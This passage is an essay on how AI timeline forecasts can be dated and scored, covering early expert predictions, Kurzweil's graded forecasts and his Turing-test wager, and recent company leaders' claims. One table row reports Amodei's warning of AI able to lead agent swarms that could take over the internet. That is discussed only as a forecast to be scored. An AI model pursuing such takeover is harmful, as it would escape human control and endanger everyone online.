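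"Within thirty years" was harder to interpret, because it could be a range or an end date. If a generation is 25 years, Minsky's "within a generation" gives 1992 as an end date, but 1979 as the midpoint of a range. Armstrong released the figures in *AI timeline prediction data* and encouraged readers to make their own estimates. He also pointed out that one of the 95 predictions was his own, made in 2007, which put AI in 2207, a date he no longer stood by.

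The research group AI Impacts made its own estimates. In its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the group objects that Armstrong's method could date "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, though the speakers probably meant much the same thing. It instead recorded the earliest year by which a statement implies that AI is more likely than not. This method is also flawed, since someone who says that AI will "obviously" exist before the year 3000 is recorded as predicting 3000. The median of all the predictions was 2037 by this method and 2030 by Armstrong's, so the choice of method affects individual predictions much more than the median.

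A prediction that names a year but gives no probability can't be given a Brier or log score. Armstrong and Sotala could only check whether each predicted year had passed, and by 2012 it had for 15 of the 95 predictions, all of them wrong. They therefore looked mainly at how far ahead people predicted AI would arrive, and whether experts' predictions differed from everyone else's.

Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to do badly. Research on expertise suggests that people develop good judgement when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. Neither is true of someone predicting the arrival of AI. The predictions disagreed widely, often by fifty years. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The failed predictions had a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert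 predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past failures.

One popular explanation for the habit of predicting AI in 15 to 25 years is that such a date makes a researcher's work sound relevant but can't embarrass them during their current career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a more cynical theory, that people predict AI just in time to save themselves from death. It fit the data poorly, since only 12 of the 55 predictors whose life expectancy they could estimate chose a date within five years of their expected death.

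A date that keeps receding is not always a sign of bias, though. Suppose someone in 1970 gave AI a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year if it had not already arrived. Their median wait would be twenty years. If AI had not arrived by 1990 and they saw no reason to change the 3.4%, it would still be twenty years. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* makes the general point that some reasonable forecasts look the same after time has passed. Decades of research should probably have moved the 3.4% up or down, but the repeated "twenty years" doesn't by itself show that anyone was careless.

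### The spreadsheet error

The comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for whether a predictor was an expert. It did have columns for how people had reached their predictions, including one headed "expert authority". In that column, 62 predictions were marked and 33 were not, exactly matching Armstrong and Sotala's counts of experts and non-experts. Kaj Sotala suggested that the column had been mistaken for a record of who was an expert, and he and Armstrong both accept that the finding was an error.

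"Expert authority" seems to have meant that an expert relied on intuition without giving further reasons, or that a non-expert relied on experts. An AI researcher who built a model to support a date therefore counted as a non-expert. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter was listed as a non-expert and Darrach, the *Life* journalist, as an expert. Good and four others, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. These repeated names made up only a little over 10% of the data, and Grace thought that the column matched real expertise fairly well, but not well enough to support the conclusion.

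AI Impacts had separately sorted the predictors into four groups by their apparent research areas and activities. Armstrong calculated new figures for these groups, and Grace published them with her correction. "AGI researchers" here means people who work specifically on general AI.

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
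| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups' predictions no longer look alike. AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose a date 10 to 25 years away, and half of the "others" put AI more than 75 years away. In AI Impacts' edited version of the data, AI researchers who made predictions since 2000 gave a median date 18 years later than AGI researchers did. These groups are small (16 and 13 people), and a difference in dates doesn't show which group is more accurate. People who expect general AI soon may also be more likely to work on it.

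The error does not affect the wide disagreement among the predictions, and 34 of the 95 still gave dates 16 to 25 years away, however the predictors are grouped. Armstrong still saw a preference for dates 10 to 25 years ahead in every group except "others", though he called the data "incredibly sparse". The preference is rather weak among AI researchers outside the AGI group, with 27% of their predictions in that fifteen-year range.

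The comparison with failed predictions has a different problem, which AI Impacts illustrates with a hypothetical case. Suppose that in 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, equal numbers of people predicted that AI was ten, twenty and thirty years away. By the end of 2010, three batches of ten-year predictions have failed, along with two batches of twenty-year predictions and one of thirty-year predictions. Ten-year predictions therefore make up half of the failures but only a third of all predictions, even though people's habits haven't changed. Because short predictions fail sooner, the failed predictions should have shorter waits, on average, than the full set. Armstrong and Sotala found that the two sets looked the same and took this as a sign that habits had not changed, but it is evidence that recent predictors were choosing shorter waits than earlier ones.

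AI Impacts also compared predictions from before and after 2000 directly and found that both groups expected similar waits for human-level AI. This comparison gives Armstrong and Sotala's suspicion some additional support, but most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so it is weak evidence about long-run trends.

In their 2026 review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues still repeat the original claim that expert forecasts were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". They don't mention Grace's correction, which she published ten years earlier, in that passage or in the chapter's references. The quotation is accurate, so checking it against the original paper would not have revealed the problem. Their broader point, that nobody can yet show that their AGI forecasts are well calibrated, doesn't depend on the claim.

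### Who makes public predictions

Even if the predictors were sorted correctly, the collection may not be representative. AI Impacts cut the 95 predictions to 65, mainly by removing duplicates, repeated predictions by the same person and survey results, since a survey of dozens of researchers had counted as much as one person's remark. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 came from three sources. Five were from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Most of those interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website that MIRI had created, so MIRI's contractors could easily find them. A search that began among machine-learning researchers might have produced quite different dates.

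Most early AI researchers published no date. Claude Shannon, a co-author of the Dartmouth proposal, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky bet that an IBM 704, a computer of the 1950s, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce of Bell Labs replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" A database can record a date for Simon's "twenty years", but not for Shannon's remark or Minsky's bet. The collection contains only three individual predictions from 1971 to 1992, all extrapolated from computer power, even though companies were investing heavily in AI during the 1980s.

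The best evidence of what less vocal researchers thought is a 1972 poll in which 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence estimated how long it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of a human adult. Michie (1973) published the results only as a graph, in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, but Muehlhauser gives the percentages from another 1973 article. The verdicts assume that no such system existed by the end of 2022, which few people would dispute.

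| Expected wait | Share of answers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | Wrong since 1992 |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% | Wrong since 2022 |
| More than 50 years | 42% | Correct |

In January 2015, AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* noted that almost three quarters of the answers could still turn out to be right. Seven years later the fifty-year group's deadline passed, and the largest group, which had answered "more than 50 years", turned out to be right. Its members didn't necessarily understand AI better than the rest, since someone who thought that machines could never think would have given the same answer. But the poll contradicts the idea that the whole field expected human-level machines within a couple of decades. The six public predictions from before 1980 in AI Impacts' data all gave waits shorter than 30 years, the median for the collection. If early predictors had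 been no more optimistic than later ones, that would happen by chance less than 2% of the time.

Selection is a natural explanation for the gap between the six predictions and the poll, but it may not be the only one. Simon, Minsky and Good made the predictions in the table between 1957 and 1967, and by 1972 researchers had seen more of the difficulties. Muehlhauser dates the field's loss of confidence to the early-to-mid 1970s at the latest, so some of Michie's respondents may have been more hopeful ten years earlier. The poll is also limited because it apparently offered no answer between 20 and 50 years, and nobody seems to have asked respondents how confident they were. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* adds that little is known about the method, including whether Michie ran the poll himself.

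Michie's own forecast in the same article was vaguer than his respondents' answers. He wrote that complete but very primitive working models of an intelligent system "now seem not very far off", and left the time from there to near-human performance for separate discussion.

Later surveys allow a rough check on selection that doesn't depend on the 1972 data. AI Impacts compared seven sets of survey answers with public predictions by similar kinds of people. Three surveys had medians 7, 11 and 23 years later than those of the public predictions, one had a median two years earlier, and three fell within the range of the public predictions. The groups are small and only loosely matched, but AI Impacts puts the typical difference at about a decade. The true gap may be larger, because people can publicly name a later year than the one by which they think AI becomes likely. Someone who agrees in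 an interview that AI will exist by 2060 is recorded as predicting 2060, even if they expect it by 2020.

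## Kurzweil's predictions and the date of the singularity

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularised the idea of the singularity in a paper for a NASA symposium in March 1993. Unlike most of the field's founders, he gave dates. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) opens with the claim that "within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." Later in the paper, Vinge predicted that superhuman intelligence would actually be created in that time. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Vinge wanted to avoid "a relative-time ambiguity", so he added: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

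These three statements appear within a few paragraphs of each other, and they now have different verdicts:

| Vinge's wording | Deadline | Verdict in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "we will have the technological means" | March 2023 | Disputable |
| "the creation of greater than human intelligence will occur" | March 2023 | False |
| "surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030" | End of 2030 | Right about 2005, open about 2030 |

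The anonymous website Boys Who Cried AI quotes the first statement and lists Vinge's prediction as closed and incorrect. That verdict is premature, because if somebody builds a superhuman machine in 2028 with much the same chips and methods that engineers had in 2023, Vinge's defenders can argue that the means existed in time. They could not defend the second statement this way.

Vinge's prediction is somewhat vague about what counts as greater than human intelligence. He thought it might come from computers, from networks that "wake up", from biology, or from interfaces so close that their users count as superhumanly intelligent. He also said that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. If that combination counted as superhuman, the event had happened by 1993, although he said he would be surprised if it came before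 2005. He obviously meant something more, but he didn't specify how much more.

The range is the most careful of the three statements, but "surprised", like Good's "more probable than not", doesn't specify an exact probability, so nobody can score it definitively. Read literally, the sentence also omits the possibility that superhuman intelligence never arrives, because never arriving is not the same as arriving after 2030.

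Still, the range has held up better than the thirty-year prediction. In *Technological Singularity*, a reprint with comments he added in 2003, Vinge (2013) still called the range "reasonable". The reprint also contains the prediction for "the next 30 years", which a careless reader could count from 1993, 2003 or 2013, whereas 2030 is a fixed date.

### Kurzweil's two dates

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who built a reading machine for the blind and commercial speech-recognition systems, has made far more dated predictions than Vinge did. His argument rests on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Engineers use each generation of information technology to build the next, so the technology's capacity and performance per dollar grow exponentially, and he thinks this growth is smooth enough to forecast.

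Kurzweil predicts human-level AI in 2029. His criterion is the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) calls this forecast one of his key and consistent predictions.

Kurzweil predicts that the singularity will arrive in 2045. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) described it as the year people would create machine intelligence a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) kept both dates but described the singularity as people merging with AI and gaining millions of times the computing power of a biological brain. The earlier book also predicted that people would merge with machines, so this is more a change of emphasis than a new theory. But data centres could meet the 2005 description without anyone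 connecting a brain to a computer, which the 2024 description requires.

Other people sometimes confuse the two dates. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu cites an article by Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil. The article's headline gives 2029 as the date of the singularity itself. Diamandis also repeats Kurzweil's claim that 86% of his predictions have come true.

### How many predictions came true?

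The 86% is for predictions in Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. He graded the predictions for 2009 twice in one year. John Rennie reports the first count, from January 2010, in *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010). Kurzweil said that 89 of his 108 predictions were entirely correct and 13 were "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years, for a total of 102, or 94%. He rated three of the other six as partially correct, two as about ten years off, and one as wrong.

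By October Kurzweil had found 147 predictions for 2009 in the same book. He rated 115 of them entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong, so his success rate fell to 86%. Some of his evidence came from after 2009. For example, he cited Apple's iPad, which went on sale in 2010, to show the spread of computers without keyboards.

Stuart Armstrong, who had turned the 95 early AI predictions into dates, thought that outsiders should do the grading. He divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and gave them to nine volunteers in random order (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*). The volunteers rated each statement as true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false. He told them to ask whether each statement would have been useful to someone planning for the future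 in 1999, and to accept anything that had come true by 2011.

One volunteer rated all 172 statements and the other eight rated at least ten each, which produced 531 ratings, or about three per statement. The ratings were 27% "true", 15% "weakly true", 14% "weakly false" and 32% "false", and the volunteers could not decide on the remaining 11%. Because one volunteer had supplied a third of the ratings, Armstrong also calculated the results with all nine volunteers weighted equally, which changed the totals by only about one percentage point.

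A second group, recruited through the volunteering website Youtopia, graded the predictions more harshly. Armstrong and his co-authors trust its results less, because nobody randomised the order and the graders could see other people's ratings. His blog post *Assessing Kurzweil* reports the group's totals. He later repeated the exercise for 2019, with 34 volunteers making 3,078 ratings of 105 statements. The results, reported in Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, were considerably worse, with 52% of ratings plainly "false".

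| Graders | Year predicted | True or weakly true | Cannot decide | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 43% | 11% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Armstrong measured agreement among the 2019 volunteers by the standard deviation of their ratings, on a scale from 1 ("true") to 5 ("false"). It would be 0 if everybody agreed, 1.4 if the ratings were spread evenly, and 2 if half the volunteers chose "true" and half "false". The standard deviation averaged 0.97, so a typical rating was about one point from the mean. The volunteers all rated five statements false, and these concerned convincing virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images that could fool people about who was in the room. They disagreed most, with a standard deviation of 1.7, about whether computers were so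 widespread that a student's lack of one was "rarely an issue".

Some statements were too obscure to grade. One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* asked what Kurzweil could have meant by predicting that a growing part of most jobs would be "concerned with the employee's own learning and skill acquisition".

The percentages also depend on how an assessor divides the book into separate predictions. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use by 2009, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true. Counted separately, they give Kurzweil one out of two, although the correct statement predicted only that local roads would stay mostly the same. He could have raised his score further by adding more predictions of that kind. Many of his predictions also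 depend on the same trend in computer chips, so they are likely to be right or wrong together.

Nobody knows what score would be good, because no other futurist made predictions on the same 172 points in 1999. Armstrong and his colleagues call 42% (apparently a sum of rounded figures) impressive because many of the predictions were specific, but they admit that this view is subjective. A reader of Armstrong's post suggested a fairer test, in which non-experts would mark in advance which of Kurzweil's new predictions they agreed with, and a grader would later check whether Kurzweil had done better than they had.

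Armstrong and colleagues conclude that Kurzweil's model of exponential progress deserves more attention than his personal judgement, because his grading of his own predictions suggests that he doesn't learn much from feedback. Their point about the grading seems fair. But the model has weaker support than it appears to, because the results for his 2019 predictions, which came out after the paper, were much worse than those for 2009.

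Some readers thought Kurzweil might be right about what would happen but too early about when. Armstrong suggested grading the 2019 predictions again in 2029, in case Kurzweil was a decade early, and in 2039, in case he expected everything to happen twice as fast as it does. If a prediction made in 1999 for 2029 had the same errors, the corrected date would be 2039 or 2059. But an average error across fields may not apply to AI. One commenter had the impression that Kurzweil did much better on software than on hardware and biology.

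### "Commonly used"

Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 "three-dimensional chips are commonly used", meaning chips built in stacked layers. He marked the prediction correct, but Rennie called it simply wrong.

The two men cited similar forecasts. Rennie cited a 2008 market survey, which projected that by 2015 stacked chips would make up about a quarter of the memory market and 6% of the rest. In his October review, Kurzweil cited analysts who expected one leading type of stacked chip to reach 6% of the whole chip market by 2015. In January he had claimed that "many if not most" new chips were three-dimensional. By October he had narrowed the claim to most image sensors and microscopic mechanical devices, and conceded that the technology was "not yet commonly used in all chips".

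The word "commonly" caused the disagreement. Kurzweil was right if it means that three-dimensional chips were on sale and some industries used them routinely, but wrong if it means that they made up a large share of all chips. In 1999, he could have prevented the argument by writing that stacked chips would account for at least 10% of chip sales in 2009.

A number makes a prediction easier to evaluate only if people agree on what to count. Kurzweil predicted that people would typically have "at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies", and he rated this essentially correct. To get close to a dozen, he counted the printer on a person's desk and said that new processors with several cores each contained several computers. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* objected that a multi-core processor is still one computer.

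Kurzweil predicted that a supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009. The number and unit were clear, so nobody had to argue about whether such a machine existed in 2009, and none did. The fastest machine in late 2010 ran at little more than an eighth of that speed. A critic called the prediction "wildly, laughably wrong", while Kurzweil said that it was off by a few years, since IBM planned to start up a machine of the right speed in 2012. Both descriptions can be accurate, because if speeds double every year, a machine that is eight times too slow is three years behind.

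Even a prediction with a date can already be true when someone makes it. Kurzweil told an audience in 2005 that "by 2010 computers will disappear" into clothing and surroundings. This was literally false, but read loosely it meant that small devices would do the work of computers. Rennie points out that many of the listeners may already have had such a device in their pockets.

### The wager with Mitch Kapor

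Kurzweil accepted much stricter terms for his 2029 prediction when he bet on it. In *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) staked $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, with the computing pioneer Mitch Kapor betting that none would. The money will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins. Wired magazine described Long Bets, the project that hosts the wager, as an attempt to improve forecasts by adding money and accountability.

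When Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950, he left out many details, including how long the conversation should last and how expert the judges should be. Kurzweil and Kapor supplied them in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002). The test is run by a committee made up of Kurzweil or his delegate, Kapor or his delegate, and a third member whom those two choose. If they can't agree, the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, chooses the third member. The committee appoints three judges and three human competitors whom the judges don't know. Nobody in these roles may have had their intelligence enhanced by machines or genetic engineering.

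Each judge spends two hours exchanging text messages with each of the four candidates, so a full trial takes 24 hours of interviews. All the candidates may invent a life story. Each judge then decides whether each candidate is a human or a machine, and ranks the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer must meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges take it for a human.
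- Its median rank equals or exceeds the median rank of at least two of the three people.

The second condition matters if the judges are generous. Suppose they judge all four candidates to be human but all rank the computer last. The computer meets the first condition but fails the second, because its median rank of 1 is below that of every human competitor.

Kapor and Kurzweil require at least three trials in a session but do not specify how many the computer must pass, so the committee must decide. Its choice could determine who wins the bet. Even a machine that nobody could tell from a person would meet the ranking condition only somewhat more than half the time, because the human competitors would be just as likely to rank highly. If it had a 60% chance of passing each trial, it would pass at least one of three 94% of the time, but all three only 22% of the time.

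Under the wager's rules, only the committee's test counts, so other claims that a machine has passed a Turing test don't settle it. In 2014, people claimed that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed one. Kurzweil had reason to welcome the news, but according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he found the chatbot lacking and published a transcript of his conversation with it. He expected a long period of doubtful claims before a machine really passed.

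In April 2026 the Long Bets page still listed both possible recipients of the money and no winner. Kurzweil can win early if a computer passes in a session before the final one in 2029, while Kapor has to wait until the end of that year. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, put the question to users of the forecasting site Metaculus, and in October 2025 the 525 people forecasting on it gave Kurzweil an 85% chance. A month later, *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*, a page on the play-money site Manifold, listed two markets on the same test at 52% and 55%. The forecasters may have disagreed about how capable the machines would be, or about whether the committee would organise a proper test in time. People can score these forecasts in January 2030.

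Kurzweil has questioned whether the result of his bet with Kapor will settle the argument. In a film he made, a computer character fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes in 2033. Kapor would win the bet in that case, but Kurzweil thinks his own vision would still be "essentially correct", because his critics expect such a machine to take centuries or never arrive.

He has a point, and a forecast with probabilities would capture it. Suppose that Kurzweil had given a 60% chance of a pass by the end of 2029 and another 25% for 2030 to 2033, and that Kapor had given 5% for each period. If no machine has passed when 2029 ends, Kapor is ahead, with a log score of −0.05 to Kurzweil's −0.92. If one then passes in 2033, Kurzweil overtakes him, with a final score of −1.39 to Kapor's −3.00. But Kurzweil bet on a single deadline and never stated such probabilities, so he can't claim credit for them.

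### What the date settles

Kurzweil's predictions could be graded because he dated them. Nobody could have organised volunteers to assess his predictions for 2009 if he had written only that stacked chips and intelligent roads were coming soon. The graders knew when to look, but they still had to decide what to look for, how to divide the text into predictions and how much lateness to forgive. Depending on those choices, between 30% and 94% of his predictions for 2009 were judged to have come true.

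Kapor and Kurzweil have already made most of the decisions about how to judge Kurzweil's prediction for 2029. His prediction that the singularity will arrive in 2045 has a date but no agreed criteria. On 1 January 2046, graders would have to choose between the billionfold increase in machine intelligence described in his 2005 book and the merged minds described in his 2024 book, and then find a way to measure whichever they chose.

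## What AI company leaders said from 2023 to 2026

The heads of AI companies usually give their predicted dates in interviews, speeches and blog posts, where they rarely have to define their terms. Kurzweil, by contrast, published his best-known dates in books and defended them for years. The table lists seven statements from three companies, starting with the least specific. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, Elon Musk founded xAI, and Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, where Marina Favaro and Jack Clark also work.

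| Speaker | Event | Date | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, early 2025 | OpenAI knows how to build AGI | None | "confident" |
| Favaro and Clark, June 2026 | AI systems build their own successors | "sooner than most institutions are prepared for" | "could" |
| Altman, 2024 | Superintelligence | "a few thousand days" | Possible |
| Musk, by March 2026 | AGI | End of 2026 | None |
| Amodei, 2023 | A model that seems like "a generally well educated human" for an hour | "two or three years" | "could" |
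| Amodei, September 2026 | AI able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the internet | Six to 12 months | Could |
| Amodei, March 2025 | Models "as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners" in many fields | "two years, three years, maybe four years" | "70 or 80 percent" |

In *Closing the AI Hype Gap*, Hamel and Zanini (2026) present Altman's confidence as an example of the claim that AGI is imminent. Altman may have meant that, but a company can know how to build something and still need ten years to build it.

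Favaro and Clark wrote about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design, build and train their successors without people directing each step. Their date, quoted in Fortune (2026), depends on how well institutions prepare. If AI reached that point in 2045 and governments had done nothing by then, it would still have come sooner than governments were prepared for.

Altman's "few thousand days" at least has a starting date, September 2024, when he wrote it. Two thousand days from then is March 2030, three thousand is December 2032 and nine thousand is May 2049. He also said that it might take longer, so he would not be proved wrong even if superintelligence had not arrived by 2050.

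Musk's date comes from a weak source, the anonymous website Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), which also accuses him of postponing his prediction by a year every January. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), also a website, supports part of this accusation by marking as missed his earlier claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Most people would agree with that verdict, but Musk could dispute it by pointing to examinations on which AI already beats everyone. He will be able to defend his new deadline, 31 December 2026, in the same way after it passes.

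The warning about a swarm of agents, which the Associated Press reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* (Boston 25 News), has a deadline between March and September 2027. It describes an ability that nobody could safely test in full. Unless an AI system takes over the internet, evaluators will have to infer from smaller experiments whether AI has that ability, and they may well disagree.

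### Amodei's two to four years

Amodei's March 2025 statement comes closest to a forecast that can be scored. He made it in an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, which published the transcript as *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He added that the models would do anything a person can do on a computer, including tasks that take months. If he meant a 75% chance by March 2029, his Brier score will be 0.06 if such models exist by then and 0.56 if they do not. But his "70 or 80 percent" may have applied to the general trend rather than to the last of his three dates.

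Amodei's March 2025 forecast is also hard to reconcile with what he wrote a month earlier. In February he expected AI to amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and "almost certainly no later than 2030". Kent's table puts "almost certain" at 93%, which leaves a 7% chance of failure. In March Amodei gave a 20% to 30% chance that the technology would stop improving within months and people would spend ten years laughing at him. In that case there would presumably be no "country of geniuses" by 2030 either. He may have lost confidence in a month, but more likely he uses such phrases loosely.

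Amodei's 2023 and 2025 forecasts were about different goals, although some critics find it suspicious that he was two or three years away in 2023 and still two to four years away in 2025. The 2023 forecast, which he gave on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, was for a model that could hold an hour's conversation like an educated person. Such a model might still be unable to do months of scientific work. When Patel interviewed him again three years later, Amodei said that the technology had improved about as he expected, give or take "a year or two". He was talking about the overall trend, but the same margin would widen a forecast of two or three years to a range of zero to five years.

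The 2023 goal is weak enough that some people would say AI has already met it, and claims that AGI has arrived often rest on similarly weak definitions. People could check such claims immediately, without waiting for a deadline, if they agreed on what AGI means, but they don't. More than a fifth of the researchers in the Cybernews poll said that AGI existed, whereas AI Forecast Ledger still listed "weakly-general AI" as pending in September 2026. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) makes the narrower claim that AI has arguably gone beyond human-level problem solving in mathematics, which a system could do while still being unable to run a shop.

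### Ninety percent of whose code?

At the same event, Amodei said that AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that after a year it "may" be writing "essentially all" of it. The forecast has since expired, and its first deadline passed in September 2025. It includes a number and a date, but Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant or what counts as writing it.

He was answering a question about jobs in general, but he introduced the forecast with "what we are finding", which might suggest that he was thinking of Anthropic. The Information, a technology news site, reported it as a prediction about "all code". *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, an analysis by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research about seven months after the forecast, took the more charitable view that he meant Anthropic's own code. It drew on public statements and private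 discussions with Anthropic employees. The table combines its estimates with Google's and Microsoft's figures for their own code.

| Whose code | What counts | Share written by AI | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | The companies' own measures | About 25% at Google in late 2024; roughly 30% at Microsoft by mid-2025 | Almost certainly false |
| All of Anthropic's | Lines merged into a shared code base | About 50% | False |
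| All of Anthropic's | Anything useful, including scripts that ran once | Probably closer to 90% than to 50% | Disputable |
| Some Anthropic teams' | Merged lines | About 90% | True, for a minority of teams |

Redwood Research prefers the second row, because people who count an engineer's code usually mean lines that colleagues use. That row excludes code that AI systems produce during their own training, since counting it could push the share close to 100% without helping any programmer. It includes code that nobody would have bothered to write without AI, as long as it is the kind of code people write.

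The word "writing" is also ambiguous. If a programmer tells an AI system exactly what to change, checks every line and corrects the mistakes, the system has produced nearly all the text even though the programmer made nearly all the decisions. Amodei expected something like this. He said that programmers would still have to specify the overall design and judge whether it was secure.

Amodei later defended the forecast without settling on what it meant. In September 2025 he said that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code, a range that would make the forecast wrong at one end and right at the other. He complained that people thought the prediction was false "because we didn't fire 90% of the engineers", which he had never predicted. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and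 at a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, he said it was true "on many teams" but not uniformly. Journalists reported the first answer, and Redwood Research blames Amodei for this more than the journalists, since he never clearly corrected it.

Anthropic's later figures conflict. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads the company's coding product, said that AI now wrote "pretty much 100%" of its code, according to Observer. Five months later Favaro and Clark put Claude's share of merged code at more than 80%. AI is unlikely to have written a smaller share in June than in January, so the two figures probably measure different things, or Cherny was exaggerating. The June figure doesn't show whether the share of merged code had reached 90%, fifteen months after Amodei's forecast. It suggests that AI was not yet writing "essentially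 all" of it, though Amodei had said only that this "may" happen.

Even a correct forecast would have meant less than many listeners supposed, because AI's share of code can rise from almost nothing to 80% while people write more code than before. Fortune also reports that Anthropic's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of it, people wrote the other 20%, which is 1.6 times as much as they used to ship in total. Redwood Research guesses that engineers at a company where AI writes 90% of the code are less than twice as productive, because much of the extra code has little value. One reader replied that a productivity gain of less than fourfold would be surprising if the company still reviewed its code properly.

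Amodei did not say how likely he thought the 90% figure was, so Redwood Research inferred a probability, much as Lehner and colleagues did for intelligence reports. If his median was four and a half months, he might have given about a 65% chance of success within six. Redwood Research's analyst judged that it did not happen, which gives a 65% forecast a Brier score of 0.42 and a log score of ln 0.35 = −1.05. The analyst had expected Amodei to be wrong and claims to have beaten him by "a little over 1 bit". A one-bit lead means having given the actual outcome twice the probability that a rival gave it. A forecast of 25% would have beaten Amodei's by 1.1 bits, a clear but modest lead. However, the analyst had not published a probability beforehand either.

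AI Forecast Ledger marks the claim about code simply as "missed". That is fair if Amodei meant everyone's code, or all of Anthropic's merged code. But the site's verdicts depend heavily on how it words the test. For example, in 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that within five years deep learning would "do better than radiologists", and that people should stop training as radiologists. The Ledger marked this as missed because the number of American radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That growth shows his advice was bad, but it doesn't measure how well machines read scans in 2021.

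By September 2026 the Ledger had settled five predictions and found one correct, that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The other three misses were Hinton's, Musk's and a claim by Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, although Altman had written that this "may" happen. The site picks "the loudest public predictions", so this poor record is weak evidence about AI forecasts in general.

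Todd is less critical of company leaders. Looking back over 18 months of progress, he finds that they were "only a little" too optimistic, and that it would have been sensible to expect whatever they promised in six months to take six to 18 months. For the 90% forecast, this would move the later deadline to September 2026. Anthropic's June figure for merged code makes it plausible that the company itself will meet that deadline. The forecast can't be checked for everyone else, because nobody counts all the code that the world's programmers write.

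Cherny and Amodei both made new forecasts in January 2026. Cherny said that most of the industry would see similar figures "in the coming months", though some companies would take longer (Fortune, 2026). At the World Economic Forum in Davos, Amodei said that AI was six to 12 months from doing most software engineering from start to finish. This is a better test than lines of code, because it includes the design decisions that he had left to people in 2025. The 12-month limit falls in January 2027. Judging the forecast will still require deciding what "most" means, and whether a system counts if it could do the work but companies have not yet let it.

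### A date with no event, and an event with no date

Nathan Benaich, who invests in AI companies through his firm, Air Street Capital, also publishes predictions about AI in an annual survey of the field. The ninth edition, *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026), came out on 8 October. Each edition contains predictions for the next twelve months and grades for the previous edition's predictions. The last of the nine predictions in the 2026 edition is "AGI 2027".

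Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, an article on a Korean website, asks how anyone will grade the prediction "AGI 2027", since it doesn't define AGI. Lee credits the report for grading its own predictions. It judged that two of last year's ten had come true, five had partly come true and three had failed. A prediction with several conditions counted as true only if all of them were met. But this rule doesn't apply to a prediction with no conditions. The grader could hardly avoid calling "AGI 2027" partly true, because AI systems will surely do something next year that they can't do now.

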